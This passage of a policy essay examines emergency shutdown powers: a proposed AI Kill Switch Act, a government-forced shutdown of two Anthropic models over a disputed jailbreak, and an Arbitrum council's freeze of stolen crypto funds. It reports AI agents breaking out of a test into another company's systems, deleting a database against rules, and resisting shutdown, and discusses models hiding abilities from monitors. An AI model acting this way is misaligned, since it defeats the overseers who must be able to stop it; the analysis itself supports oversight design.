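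For other weapons, there is still no treaty specifically on autonomy. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers, ended a review conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate one. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing laws of war already covered such weapons. Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, blames Russia for blocking formal negotiations.

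The parties instead told a group of government experts to draft an "international instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and postponed deciding whether it will be binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding agreement or are open to negotiating one, but the convention works by consensus, so a single country can block one. While the talks continue, countries can keep developing and using these weapons under the existing laws of war.

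### Who sets the limits on lethal use

A company that supplies AI to the armed forces can also try to limit its use. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use the company's Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose and, after the two sides failed to agree, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September 2026. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear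 the case it lost.

Anthropic wanted a stricter limit than the directive, which permits autonomous weapons after senior review. Its case is that any business may decline to sell a product for a use it considers dangerous, particularly when it knows better than the buyer how often the product fails. But nobody elected Anthropic, and a rival without the same scruples can take over the contract. A contractual limit also depends on a definition of autonomous weapons that both sides accept. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, considers the lack of an agreed definition a critical gap.

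In its June 2026 memorandum, the White House tells agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's approval. This is reasonable for a system already in use, since a supplier that switched it off during a battle could endanger soldiers and would not be accountable to them or to voters. The case is weaker against a company that states its conditions before signing, because the Pentagon can then buy from someone else.

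An elected president leads the executive, but the executive also uses the weapons and can rewrite or waive its own directive without a vote. Congress has the better claim to set the outer limits because it does not conduct the strikes and must debate and pass its rules in public. The Senate committee's draft would write the directive's review process into law, require a way to stop each system and create a record of failures and near misses. It would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and also require that people be able to supervise the weapons. According to Liang, the Pentagon office that would have to check whether the weapons work as intended faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

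## Government orders to shut down an AI model

In June 2026, the Commerce Department made Anthropic switch off two of its AI models, and users worldwide lost access to them. A week earlier, the White House had told agencies to keep companies from switching off the armed forces' AI. The government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and no law set out when it could shut one down or how the company could object. Members of Congress have since proposed such a law, but the best-known bill would probably not have covered this shutdown.

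### How a limit on foreigners became a worldwide shutdown

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5.21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). The department told the company to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest and most powerful models, for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

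Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality. An internet address shows roughly where someone is, so blocking foreign countries would not have blocked a French student in Boston. Within hours, Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone. If the government had named particular countries or customers, the company could probably have blocked only those.

The letter probably imposed a legal licence requirement, a kind of prior approval under which foreigners could not use the models until Commerce agreed. In practice, it worked as an order to shut the models down, and Americans lost access too. Anthropic's customers got the models back on 1 July, about 18 days later, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

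### The dispute over the jailbreak

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way to get a model to do what its safeguards are supposed to prevent. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a newspaper report that Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, had raised the matter with the White House. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated the jailbreak and that it could make a cyber weapon work. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and sent the letter only after the company refused.

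Anthropic described the same jailbreak as narrow. It said a tester had found a handful of minor vulnerabilities, which the government had known about before Fable's release and which also existed in other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It did not think this justified recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use.

An independent tester could have settled much of this by checking what the jailbreak let someone do that other models would not. That comparison matters because an attacker who loses one model can switch to another. A day of shutdown is worthwhile if

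p × (1 − s) × H > D

where p is the chance that someone would use the jailbreak for a serious attack that day, s is the share of attackers who could do the same with another model, H is the harm of an attack and D is what the shutdown costs users per day. Suppose an attack would do $5 billion of harm and the shutdown costs $20 million a day. If no other model would do (s = 0), a daily risk above 0.4% justifies the shutdown. If four attackers in five could simply switch, the risk must be above 2%. The government and Anthropic were therefore arguing about s as much as about how dangerous Fable was.

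D includes both lost business and the loss of a tool for defenders. Just Security reports that allied governments were already using Mythos to look for security holes in critical systems before the shutdown.

Many people suspected another motive. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's supply-chain designation. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Amazon had apparently raised a specific security problem, so none of this proves that Commerce acted out of hostility, but a government that keeps its reasons secret cannot convincingly rebut the suspicion.

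### Treating a chatbot as an export

In the days after the shutdown, the government published neither the letter nor its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks that Commerce most likely relied on its export regulations, which restrict sensitive "technology" as well as goods. Releasing such technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Whether this covers an AI model depends on what the government regarded as the export:

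- The model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. These fit the regulations best, because anyone with the weights and enough computers could run a copy. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on them would have affected only foreign employees.
- Dangerous answers. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use certain controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks, and a model's answer might contain some. This would justify blocking every foreign user only if Anthropic's filters could not stop such answers.
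- Any use of the model. Export controls have traditionally not applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the existing rules fell short.

According to Anthropic, the letter restricted any use of the two models. The legal argument is weakest for that kind of restriction, but Rozenshtein still considers the legal framework plausible, and more plausible than the one behind the Pentagon's designation.

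Commerce probably used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department privately tell a company that it now needs an export licence, without consulting the public first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the power concerns activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction, and that Commerce has used it fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Such letters usually concern particular buyers, but this one covered every foreigner in the world.

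Ten days earlier, the president had signed an executive order setting up voluntary reviews of new models. As the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* notes, the order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It gave Anthropic no warning that Commerce might require a licence for a model already on sale.

If Sacks is right, Anthropic had a chance to respond before the letter came. But no impartial official heard its side, no published standard defined an unacceptable jailbreak, and customers did not know how long the shutdown would last. American export law exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the general statute for challenging federal agencies in court, so Anthropic would probably have had to argue that the order violated the Constitution or exceeded the department's powers. In Germany, the authority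 would have had to give written reasons, and a court could have suspended the order.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced on 23 July by Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to order an AI model shut down. It applies to AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers companies that offer such a system to others as an online service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts personal, academic and non-commercial uses, and the department would update the definitions every year.

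The revenue test might exclude new models such as Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had presumably earned nothing in 2025. If the department had to count revenue for each model separately, a company's newest and most capable model would be outside the law until the year after it first earned $500 million. The sponsors probably meant to count the revenue from all of a company's large models, but the wording is ambiguous.

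Each company would have to be able to stop a model's output, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the model down altogether. The department would also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

An emergency order would work like this:

1. Report. The company tells the department about an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it.
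2. Finding. The Secretary of Homeland Security consults the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and determines that an incident covered by the bill has occurred.
3. Order. The Secretary orders action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company acts as soon as practicable, preserves the model's weights and records, and tells users how the order affects them. The department then checks that it has complied.
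4. Petition. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force meanwhile.
5. Answer. The Secretary has five days to decide. If the Secretary does not answer, the law treats the petition as refused.
6. Court. The company can ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days of receiving it.

If the letter of 12 June had been an order under this bill, Anthropic would have had until 14 June to petition and would have had an answer by 19 June, because a lack of reply by then would have counted as one. It would have had until 11 August to go to court. This would have been clearly better than what happened, because the company would have known whom to ask, by when, and which court could overrule the answer.

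Under this bill, a shutdown order stays in force if the Secretary does not respond in time, whereas a Medicaid agency that is late has to keep paying. The sponsors could argue that a dangerous model should not restart because an official was ill or overworked. But the Secretary would be reviewing their own order, so the first independent review would come from the court. The order also has no fixed end, unlike a trading halt. If it expired after a couple of weeks unless the department persuaded a judge to confirm it, a forgotten shutdown could not go on for months.

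The bill protects companies better against fines than against shutdowns. The department can fine a company up to $2 million a day for violations, and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, but only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. It can order a shutdown without either. That makes some sense because an emergency can't wait for a hearing, but a wrongful shutdown could easily cost a company more than a fine.

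The fine might not deter the largest companies. At $20 million a day, a year of defiance would cost $7.3 billion, and a company that earned more than that from the model could pay the fine and still have money left toward its other costs. The department would then have to ask the Attorney General to sue, and a judge could order the company to obey.

The Secretary must report every order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report. It also exempts the companies' non-public information from freedom of information laws. Some of that secrecy is necessary, because publishing a jailbreak would help others use it. But customers who had lost a service might never find out whether the order was justified.

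### Whether the bill would have covered June or July

Four kinds of incident permit an order, and all of them must happen outside testing.

| Incident | The facts of June |
|---|---|
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the model down | Nobody reported any, and Anthropic complied within hours |
| Unintended behaviour that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage | Nobody reported an attack that used the jailbreak |
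| The model hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system | Neither side claimed this |
| Loss of control: the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | Doubtful, because a person who jailbreaks a model chooses the goal |

What happened in June did not clearly meet any of the bill's triggers. The government could plausibly have relied only on loss of control, by arguing that helping a hacker is not a goal Anthropic intended. But the bill's examples of lost control involve models that disobey instructions, change their own safety rules or obtain their own weights, and Fable had followed its user's instructions too readily. The jailbreak also came from a tester, so the exclusion for testing might have applied.

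To use the emergency power, the Secretary must find that an incident "has occurred", so an official who learned of a serious jailbreak would generally have to wait until someone used it. A stricter government might consider this a flaw. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) quotes Brad Carson, a supporter, praising the bill for letting the government act on a "credible risk". In the bill, that phrase describes when companies' milder measures should apply and does not appear in the emergency power.

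The press release also presents the bill as an answer to an incident at OpenAI. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent went rogue during a security test, which led to a break-in at Hugging Face, an AI start-up. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July, two days before the sponsors introduced the bill. But every page of the copy on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, so the drafters had apparently finished before the public knew about the break-in.

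That may explain why the bill fits the incident poorly. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill excludes testing and covers systems that companies offer to others. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the test environment was no longer controlled once the agent reached another company's computers. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it does not define.

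The exclusion protects useful testing. Developers provoke dangerous behaviour in tests so that they can correct it, and they would test less if every alarming result could lead to a shutdown. The sponsors could keep this protection and still cover the July incident by excluding only tests whose effects stay on the developer's own systems.

In other respects the bill is too broad, because its definition of loss of control does not require harm. The Claude-based agent that deleted PocketOS's database broke the company's rules, and an official could classify that as disobedience in a "high-stakes context". The Secretary might then order Anthropic to restrict a model because one start-up lost bookings. A full shutdown would be excessive, but the bill's only safeguard against it is the requirement that orders be "proportionate".

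### Rival proposals

By late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants the House to pass it before this Congress ends in early January, after which someone would have to introduce it again. He would be in a better position to promote it in the next Congress, because House Democrats will hold the majority and have elected him to their fourth-highest post.

Three other House members published an outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The Act would let the government stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", so officials could intervene before any damage, as Commerce did in June. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that nobody has said what evidence would prove such a danger. A trigger of this kind would need something like the independent test that was missing in June, because otherwise the official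 who wants the shutdown also decides whether the danger is serious.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) also lists Senate bill S. 5417 and a House bill from Representative Thomas Kean as kill switch proposals. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on overseeing advanced models, concerns a different dispute, whether federal rules should replace state ones. As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding their own duties on audits and incident reports. According to a November summary, the bill would let states keep stricter laws.

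California may act first. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI rules that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). The order asked experts to consider a shutdown power but did not create one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the experts' recommendations, which came out two months later. Companies would develop independently verified plans for shutting their models down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

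Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the state would use this power when a company refused to contain a system itself. The company, whose staff know the system best, would have the first chance to deal with it, and an official who wanted a shutdown would have to show that the company had failed to act. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on "real shutdown authority". The plan is not yet law, and legislators cannot propose bills until 7 December.

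Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to delay a British AI bill until there are international principles. This would avoid a patchwork of national rules, but it leaves Britain, which uses American models, with no say over when the US government shuts them down.

### What someone can switch off

Feldgoise and colleagues at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describe several levels at which someone could interrupt an AI system, although lawmakers talk as if each model had a kill switch. At each level the action can be narrow or broad, and the person able to carry it out may not work for the developer.

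| Level | Who would usually act | A narrow action | A broad action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | The developer | Suspend one account | Cut off every user, as Anthropic did in June |
| Software that connects the model to tools | Whoever makes or runs that software | Block one program | Block every agent that uses the model |
| Network | An internet or cloud provider | Block one internet address | Disconnect many addresses |
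| Hardware | The data centre's operator | Disconnect one chip | Cut power to the building |

The broader the action, the more it hurts people who have nothing to do with the incident. If a criminal is using a model through one account, the developer can suspend that account without affecting anyone else. Cutting power to the data centre would also stop the criminal, but it would shut down the software of every hospital and shop that relies on the same building. To minimise damage, an official needs to find out where the incident comes from and who can take the narrowest action that would end it.

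The narrow switches stop working if an agent gets out of the developer's systems unnoticed. Suspending its account does little if it is running on other people's computers, and finding all of those may take help from an internet provider and several cloud companies, and might still fail. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that AI models have already tried to resist shutdown in several ways, so the switch is safer where the model cannot reach it.

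The AI Kill Switch Act places duties on companies that run models as a service, so it would work mainly at the first level. It would not help with a model whose developer had published the weights, since anyone who had downloaded a copy could keep running it. Its emergency power does not cover internet providers or data centres unless they also meet the bill's tests for an AI company.

The company that provides the hardware can also have its own interests. Amazon's warning about Fable may have been more credible because a shutdown would cost Amazon money. But a cloud provider that sells a competing model would have an incentive to support a shutdown, so the government should not depend on one company's word that another company's product is dangerous.

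### Thirty-five seconds and fifteen days

Companies can halt their own systems much faster than a government can order them to. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

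How long an incident lasts depends on three periods:

T = t(detect) + t(decide) + t(stop)

The agent at PocketOS deleted the database in nine seconds, so a 35-second halt like OpenAI's would have come too late even if someone had ordered it the moment the agent started. If Knight Capital had ordered such a halt at the first sign of trouble, it would have built up nearly $90 million of unwanted positions instead of more than $6 billion. But Knight's staff looked for the cause first, and a faster halt would not have shortened that delay.

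For a government, the first two periods are much longer. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company could wait 15 days before reporting an incident, and the Secretary would then consult two other officials. California's experts want to cut the reporting period to 48 hours, which is still about 5,000 times as long as OpenAI's halt takes. Fast accidents therefore need an automatic halt, or a person at the company who is authorized to stop a system without asking anyone. A government order is more useful when the danger continues for weeks, or when the company knows about it and refuses to act.

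Under OpenAI's system, the company itself decides whether to halt. It would lose money by halting a commercial service, while much of the harm from continuing might fall on outsiders like Hugging Face. California sued OpenAI in November to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. If such lawsuits succeed, companies will have more reason to stop their systems early, but only to prevent harm that victims can trace to the company and that the company can afford to pay for.

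### Who should be able to give the order

Supporters of a shutdown law argue that the government already has the power to shut down AI models and is using it badly. Lieu's office complained that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June. A statute would at least name the official who can order a shutdown, list the grounds and let the company go to court. This is a good argument for having a law, but the AI Kill Switch Act does not repeal or limit the export rules, so an administration that could not meet the bill's conditions could still send another letter under those rules.

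They also argue that people will trust AI with more important work if someone can stop it. Mark Beall, the president of the AI Policy Network, compared the bill to the brakes that let cars go fast. The sponsors cite a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll asked whether companies should be able to shut their models down, which hardly anyone opposes. Giving a politician the power to order a shutdown is more controversial, and some of the 86% may not support that.

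The critics' most serious worry is that a government could abuse the power to shut down a model. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argues that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who decides, what gets shut down and when a shutdown is justified. An administration that disliked a company could look for a small loss of control to use as a pretext, shut down the company's best model and let rivals take its customers. It might not have to give the order, because a company that fears a shutdown has a reason to give way on other matters, such as how the armed forces may use its models.

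On 10 June, two days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block a model if independent testing showed unacceptable risks, with safeguards against political favouritism. Yann LeCun, formerly head of AI research at Meta, said that Amodei had brought the shutdown on himself by spreading fear. But Commerce acted without the independent testing or the safeguards, so the June shutdown is poor evidence against Amodei's proposal.

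Dependence on a model is a problem even when the government acts in good faith. A hospital or bank that builds its work around one model cannot replace it quickly. The bill tells the department to consider critical infrastructure when it writes the general rules, but an emergency order has to be proportionate only to the incident, so a Secretary could meet that requirement without considering who would lose the service. At a minimum, the order should also have to be proportionate to the harm it causes, and companies should have to keep an earlier model ready for customers who cannot interrupt their work.

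Foreign users have even less protection. Reacting to the June shutdown, the French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau warned that a country relying on others' technology can be "unplugged overnight". The White House had told its own agencies a week earlier to guard against that risk, but foreign governments and other customers cannot petition the Secretary under the AI Kill Switch Act, because only the company that receives the order can do so.

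## A blockchain constitution that delays its own decisions

Users of Fable and Mythos lost access within hours of the government's letter, whereas users of Arbitrum, a financial network, normally get at least 18 days to move their money elsewhere before a vote changes the software they depend on. Other software enforces the wait, so the winning majority cannot skip it. But nine members of an elected council can act immediately in an emergency, and in April 2026 they used this power to take about $71 million out of a suspected thief's account.

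### Who governs Arbitrum

Arbitrum is a blockchain, a shared record of who owns what, maintained by many computers. The computers also run programs called smart contracts, which can lend money or exchange currencies without anyone approving each transaction. Each account, or "address", has a private key, and money normally leaves the account only if its owner signs the transfer with that key. Arbitrum runs on top of Ethereum, a larger blockchain whose currency is ether (ETH). Arbitrum processes transactions for lower fees than Ethereum does, then records the results on Ethereum.

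Holders of a token called ARB govern the network. Each token carries one vote, and holders can delegate their votes to someone else. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* (a DAO is a "decentralised autonomous organisation") sets out what they may decide and how. Smart contracts enforce some of these rules, and people have to follow the others. For instance, software can count votes, but people have to judge whether a candidate for the council has a conflict of interest.

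A proposal to change the network includes the program that will make the change. If the proposal passes, the program runs after the waiting periods, and no official has to carry out the decision.

### Time to leave

Changes to the constitution or the network's software need more votes for than against. They also need a quorum of half the delegated tokens, but never less than 150 million or more than 450 million. Voting takes 14 to 16 days. An approved change then waits three times:

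1. Eight days on Arbitrum. Users who object can start withdrawing their money.
2. At least one challenge period, usually about a week. Arbitrum reports the decision to Ethereum, which does not act on the report until people have had time to dispute a false one. Withdrawals wait for the same reason.
3. Three days on Ethereum. Users whose withdrawals have arrived can collect their money.

Suppose voting ends on 1 June. The first wait ends on 9 June, the challenge period ends on 16 June, and the change takes effect on 19 June. Someone who starts a withdrawal on 9 June can collect the money on 16 June, three days before the change, but someone who waits until 14 June cannot collect it until 21 June, when the new software is already running.

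Proposals that only spend the organisation's own money wait just three days, presumably because they do not change the software that holds users' deposits.

Arbitrum's delay gives the losing side time to leave before a change takes effect. The losing side cannot block the change, and nobody has to review it, whereas the hold in a welfare appeal or a German objection gives someone time to review the decision. The delay protects someone with savings in ETH well, because they can hold them on Ethereum instead. It gives much less protection to a business that has built its product on Arbitrum and would lose its customers by moving.

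### Nine signatures and no delay

The process takes at least 42 days, counting an optional week for a non-binding poll called a temperature check. That is too long if a thief could exploit a flaw today, and publishing the repair in advance would reveal the flaw to thieves. Arbitrum's constitution therefore has an emergency clause, as many national constitutions do, which lets nine of the twelve Security Council members make any software upgrade immediately in a "true security emergency". Afterwards they must publish a report explaining what they did and why it was justified.

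Nine members can also make routine changes without a vote, but those changes go through the same delays as an approved proposal. The council can skip both the vote and the delays only in an emergency.

The software requires nine signatures but does not check whether there is an emergency. The signatures, like nuclear launch codes, prove only that the order came from people authorized to give it.

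The clause seems to be meant for cases like a repair made in May 2026. According to the post *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the Arbitrum Foundation, which supports the network, told the council on 22 May about a flaw in a contract in the voting system. The contract accepts approved decisions from the bridge between Arbitrum and Ethereum, and the flaw could have removed the bridge's permission to submit them. The council repaired the flaw less than three days later, and no money was at risk.

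### How the council froze 30,766 ETH

The April case was less ordinary and involved rsETH, a token issued by KelpDAO that represents a claim on ETH. To move rsETH from one blockchain to another, the owner gives it up on the first and a "bridge" releases the same amount on the second. On 18 April thieves got the bridge to release 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, although nobody had given up any. LayerZero, which supplied the bridge's technology, blamed KelpDAO for relying on a single verifier to confirm each transfer. KelpDAO replied that this was LayerZero's default setting.

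The thieves pledged more than three-quarters of the rsETH to Aave, a lending service, and borrowed mostly ETH against it. By the evening of 20 April, 30,766 ETH was in an address on Arbitrum.

Arbitrum had no command for freezing an account, so the council temporarily changed the software. *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), its report on the freeze, describes the method:

1. Arbitrum's contributors prepared a transaction, and council members verified and signed it.
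2. The transaction replaced the "inbox", a contract that passes instructions from Ethereum to Arbitrum, with a version that could issue instructions in another account's name.
3. It issued an instruction in the thief's name, which sent the ETH to an address that only Arbitrum's governance can release it from.
4. It put the original inbox back.

The last three steps formed a single unit, so either all of them happened or none did, and nobody else could use the altered inbox in between.

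The council's report dates the freeze to 11:26 p.m. Eastern time on 21 April, but the correct date must be 20 April. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared at 12:26 a.m. on 21 April, an hour after the freeze, and the announcement cited in The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* gives 20 April. The report may have used the date in universal time, which was already 21 April.

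According to the statement The Block quotes, the council "acted with input from law enforcement as to the exploiter's identity". It is unclear which agency provided that input and whether it had asked for the freeze. The council's own report did not mention law enforcement.

The case for acting quickly was strong. If the council had picked the wrong address, the owner would have lost the use of $71 million for about seven weeks, the time it takes to approve a release. At 10% interest a year, that would have cost just under $1 million. If the address was the thief's, waiting for a vote would probably have cost the victims the whole $71 million. The freeze was therefore worthwhile if the chance that the address was right exceeded about 1.3%. This calculation leaves out the effect on everyone else, who learned that nine people can move a user's money without that user's keys.

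### A vote, and then a court

With the ETH locked away, no emergency remained to justify skipping a vote, and the council left the next step to the token holders. Aave Labs, KelpDAO and colleagues (2026), in *[Constitutional] AIP*, proposed on 25 April that a recovery fund use the ETH to compensate holders of rsETH. (AIP stands for Arbitrum Improvement Proposal.) They disclosed that the theft had affected them and that the fund would benefit from the release.

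They expected the process to take 49 days. Several members wanted it to go faster because borrowers at Aave could get into trouble during the wait. The forum discussion and the temperature check are optional, and skipping them would have saved two weeks. The other five weeks were voting and compulsory delays.

Members also disagreed about who should get the ETH. Some wanted Arbitrum's users to recover everything before anyone else got a share, because Arbitrum's council had saved the ETH. Others replied that the ETH had not come from Arbitrum's treasury, so the network's users had no special claim. If the council had been able to distribute the ETH as well as freeze it, nine people might have made this decision within hours.

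A second hold came on 1 May, when the lawyer Charlie Gerstein posted a restraining notice in the forum thread *[Constitutional] AIP* on behalf of people with unpaid American court judgments against North Korea. DL News reported that they include Han Kim and Yong Kim, relatives of a South Korean clergyman whom North Korean agents abducted in 2000. The judgments total about $877 million before interest. Early findings suggested that the North Korean hacking group Lazarus had carried out the theft, so the creditors argued that the ETH belonged to North Korea and that they could collect it. Aave and many members replied that theft does not transfer ownership.

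In New York such a notice can stop a transfer for up to a year, and ignoring it is contempt of court. But creditors who restrain property that belongs to someone else must compensate the owner for any damage. Arbitrum's constitution does not provide for compensation if the council freezes the wrong account.

Some delegates abstained from the temperature check because of the legal risk, but it passed with 90.96% support, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). On 8 May the court allowed a binding vote on one transfer only, to Aave LLC, an American company in the Aave group. The restraint would still apply to the ETH after the transfer, so Aave LLC could hold it but not spend it. Aave Labs and colleagues rewrote their proposal to match these terms.

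L2BEAT, a group that monitors networks like Arbitrum, voted for the transfer and argued in *[Constitutional] AIP* that the court had not forced the organisation to choose it. Members could indeed have voted no and left the ETH where it was, but the court had ruled out their original plan for the time being. In the same thread, one delegate compared the proposal's text with its program and found that the program would send 0.05 ETH less, about $100. A developer said the difference probably covered the transaction fee. The constitution justifies the delay as time for people to leave, but it also gives them a chance to check what they are approving.

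The court has apparently not decided who owns the ETH. In mid-May Judge Margaret Garnett asked for more arguments and moved the hearing to June, according to OneKey's *NY Judge Postpones Hearing on Aave's Bid to Unlock $71M* (2026). The outcome of that hearing is unclear. If the transfer went ahead, the ETH is in a wallet that Aave LLC controls, and the company cannot use it without the court's permission.

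### The second freeze

The council used the same method after thieves robbed Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, on 29 October. Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026) reports that the council took 8,425 ETH and about 74.6 million ARB from the thieves' address on 30 October. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) dates the seizure to 29 October. On either date, the council acted faster than it had in April.

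Binance asked for the money on 5 November. The vote reached its quorum on 2 December and was due to close two days later. Even if the request passed, the waiting periods would delay the release until about 22 December.

Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026) reported that a court in Abu Dhabi had given holders of the stolen assets six weeks to hand them over, and listed the Arbitrum Foundation among those affected. Six weeks is long enough for the waiting periods to finish. If a court demanded the assets within a week, the foundation could not make the software release them sooner, but the council could if it were willing to call a court order an emergency.

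### Whether the council had the right

In one respect the council had better authority than the Commerce Department had for its letter to Anthropic. Token holders had elected the council's members, given it an emergency power in a published document and specified how many members must agree to use that power. Token holders replace six of the twelve members each year, so members normally serve for two years. The constitution advises against electing more than three people from one organisation, because four members can block a decision.

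Voting power depends on how much ARB a person owns, however, and many of the people affected own none. They cannot vote on the council or its powers, even if they keep their savings on Arbitrum. They can normally leave, but not after the council has frozen their account. To get the money back, they would need someone to submit a proposal, which requires the support of a million tokens, worth about $157,000 in early November. There is no hearing, and the ETH stays frozen until a vote succeeds.

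Removing a member is also harder than it sounds. At least 10% of all votable tokens must vote for removal or abstain, and five-sixths of the votes must be in favour. About 10 billion ARB exist, and if only 4 billion of them counted as votable, removal would need 400 million votes. But the quorum in the Binance vote was 150 million, the minimum, which implies that holders had delegated no more than 300 million tokens altogether. It would be easier to abolish the emergency power, since that takes only a simple majority and the ordinary quorum. (Nine members of the council can also remove a colleague.)

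The April freeze fits the word "emergency" only loosely. The constitution's example is a critical flaw that could significantly compromise one of Arbitrum's own chains. In April, Arbitrum's software was working properly, and the thieves had broken into somebody else's bridge. The constitution introduces its example with "such as", which leaves room for other emergencies. A large theft in progress is a reasonable candidate, but it is then hard to see where the limit lies, or whether the council would act for a victim who had lost $50,000. In its report, the council explained how it had moved the ETH but not why this theft qualified as an emergency.

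In the same forum discussion where they thanked the council, members asked what conditions justify bypassing a vote, who may request a freeze, whether the authorities must ask first, and how soon a vote must follow. Robby Greenfield, who supported the freeze, pointed out in *Security Council Emergency Action* that the council had shown it could impersonate any address, and asked what would stop it from doing so for other purposes. He also asked when Arbitrum would be mature enough to give the power up. Another member praised the freeze as a middle way between slow voting and unlimited control by administrators, because the council had acted "within a narrow scope". But the council chose that scope itself, and the rules would have allowed any upgrade that nine council members considered a response to an emergency.

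Greenfield's comparison with Aave is the best argument against abolishing the council's power to freeze funds. Aave makes such decisions by vote, and by his account it could not adjust its risk settings quickly enough after the theft, when about $8 billion was exposed. Publishing a policy on freezes would be better than abolishing the power. The policy could limit freezes to thefts above a certain size, require the council to disclose its evidence once the police agree, and require the money to be returned automatically if token holders have not voted within, say, 90 days. An automatic return would need an exception for money that a court has restrained, and it might give stolen funds back to a thief if too few people voted. It would therefore be safer to extend the freeze only with the approval of someone outside the council.

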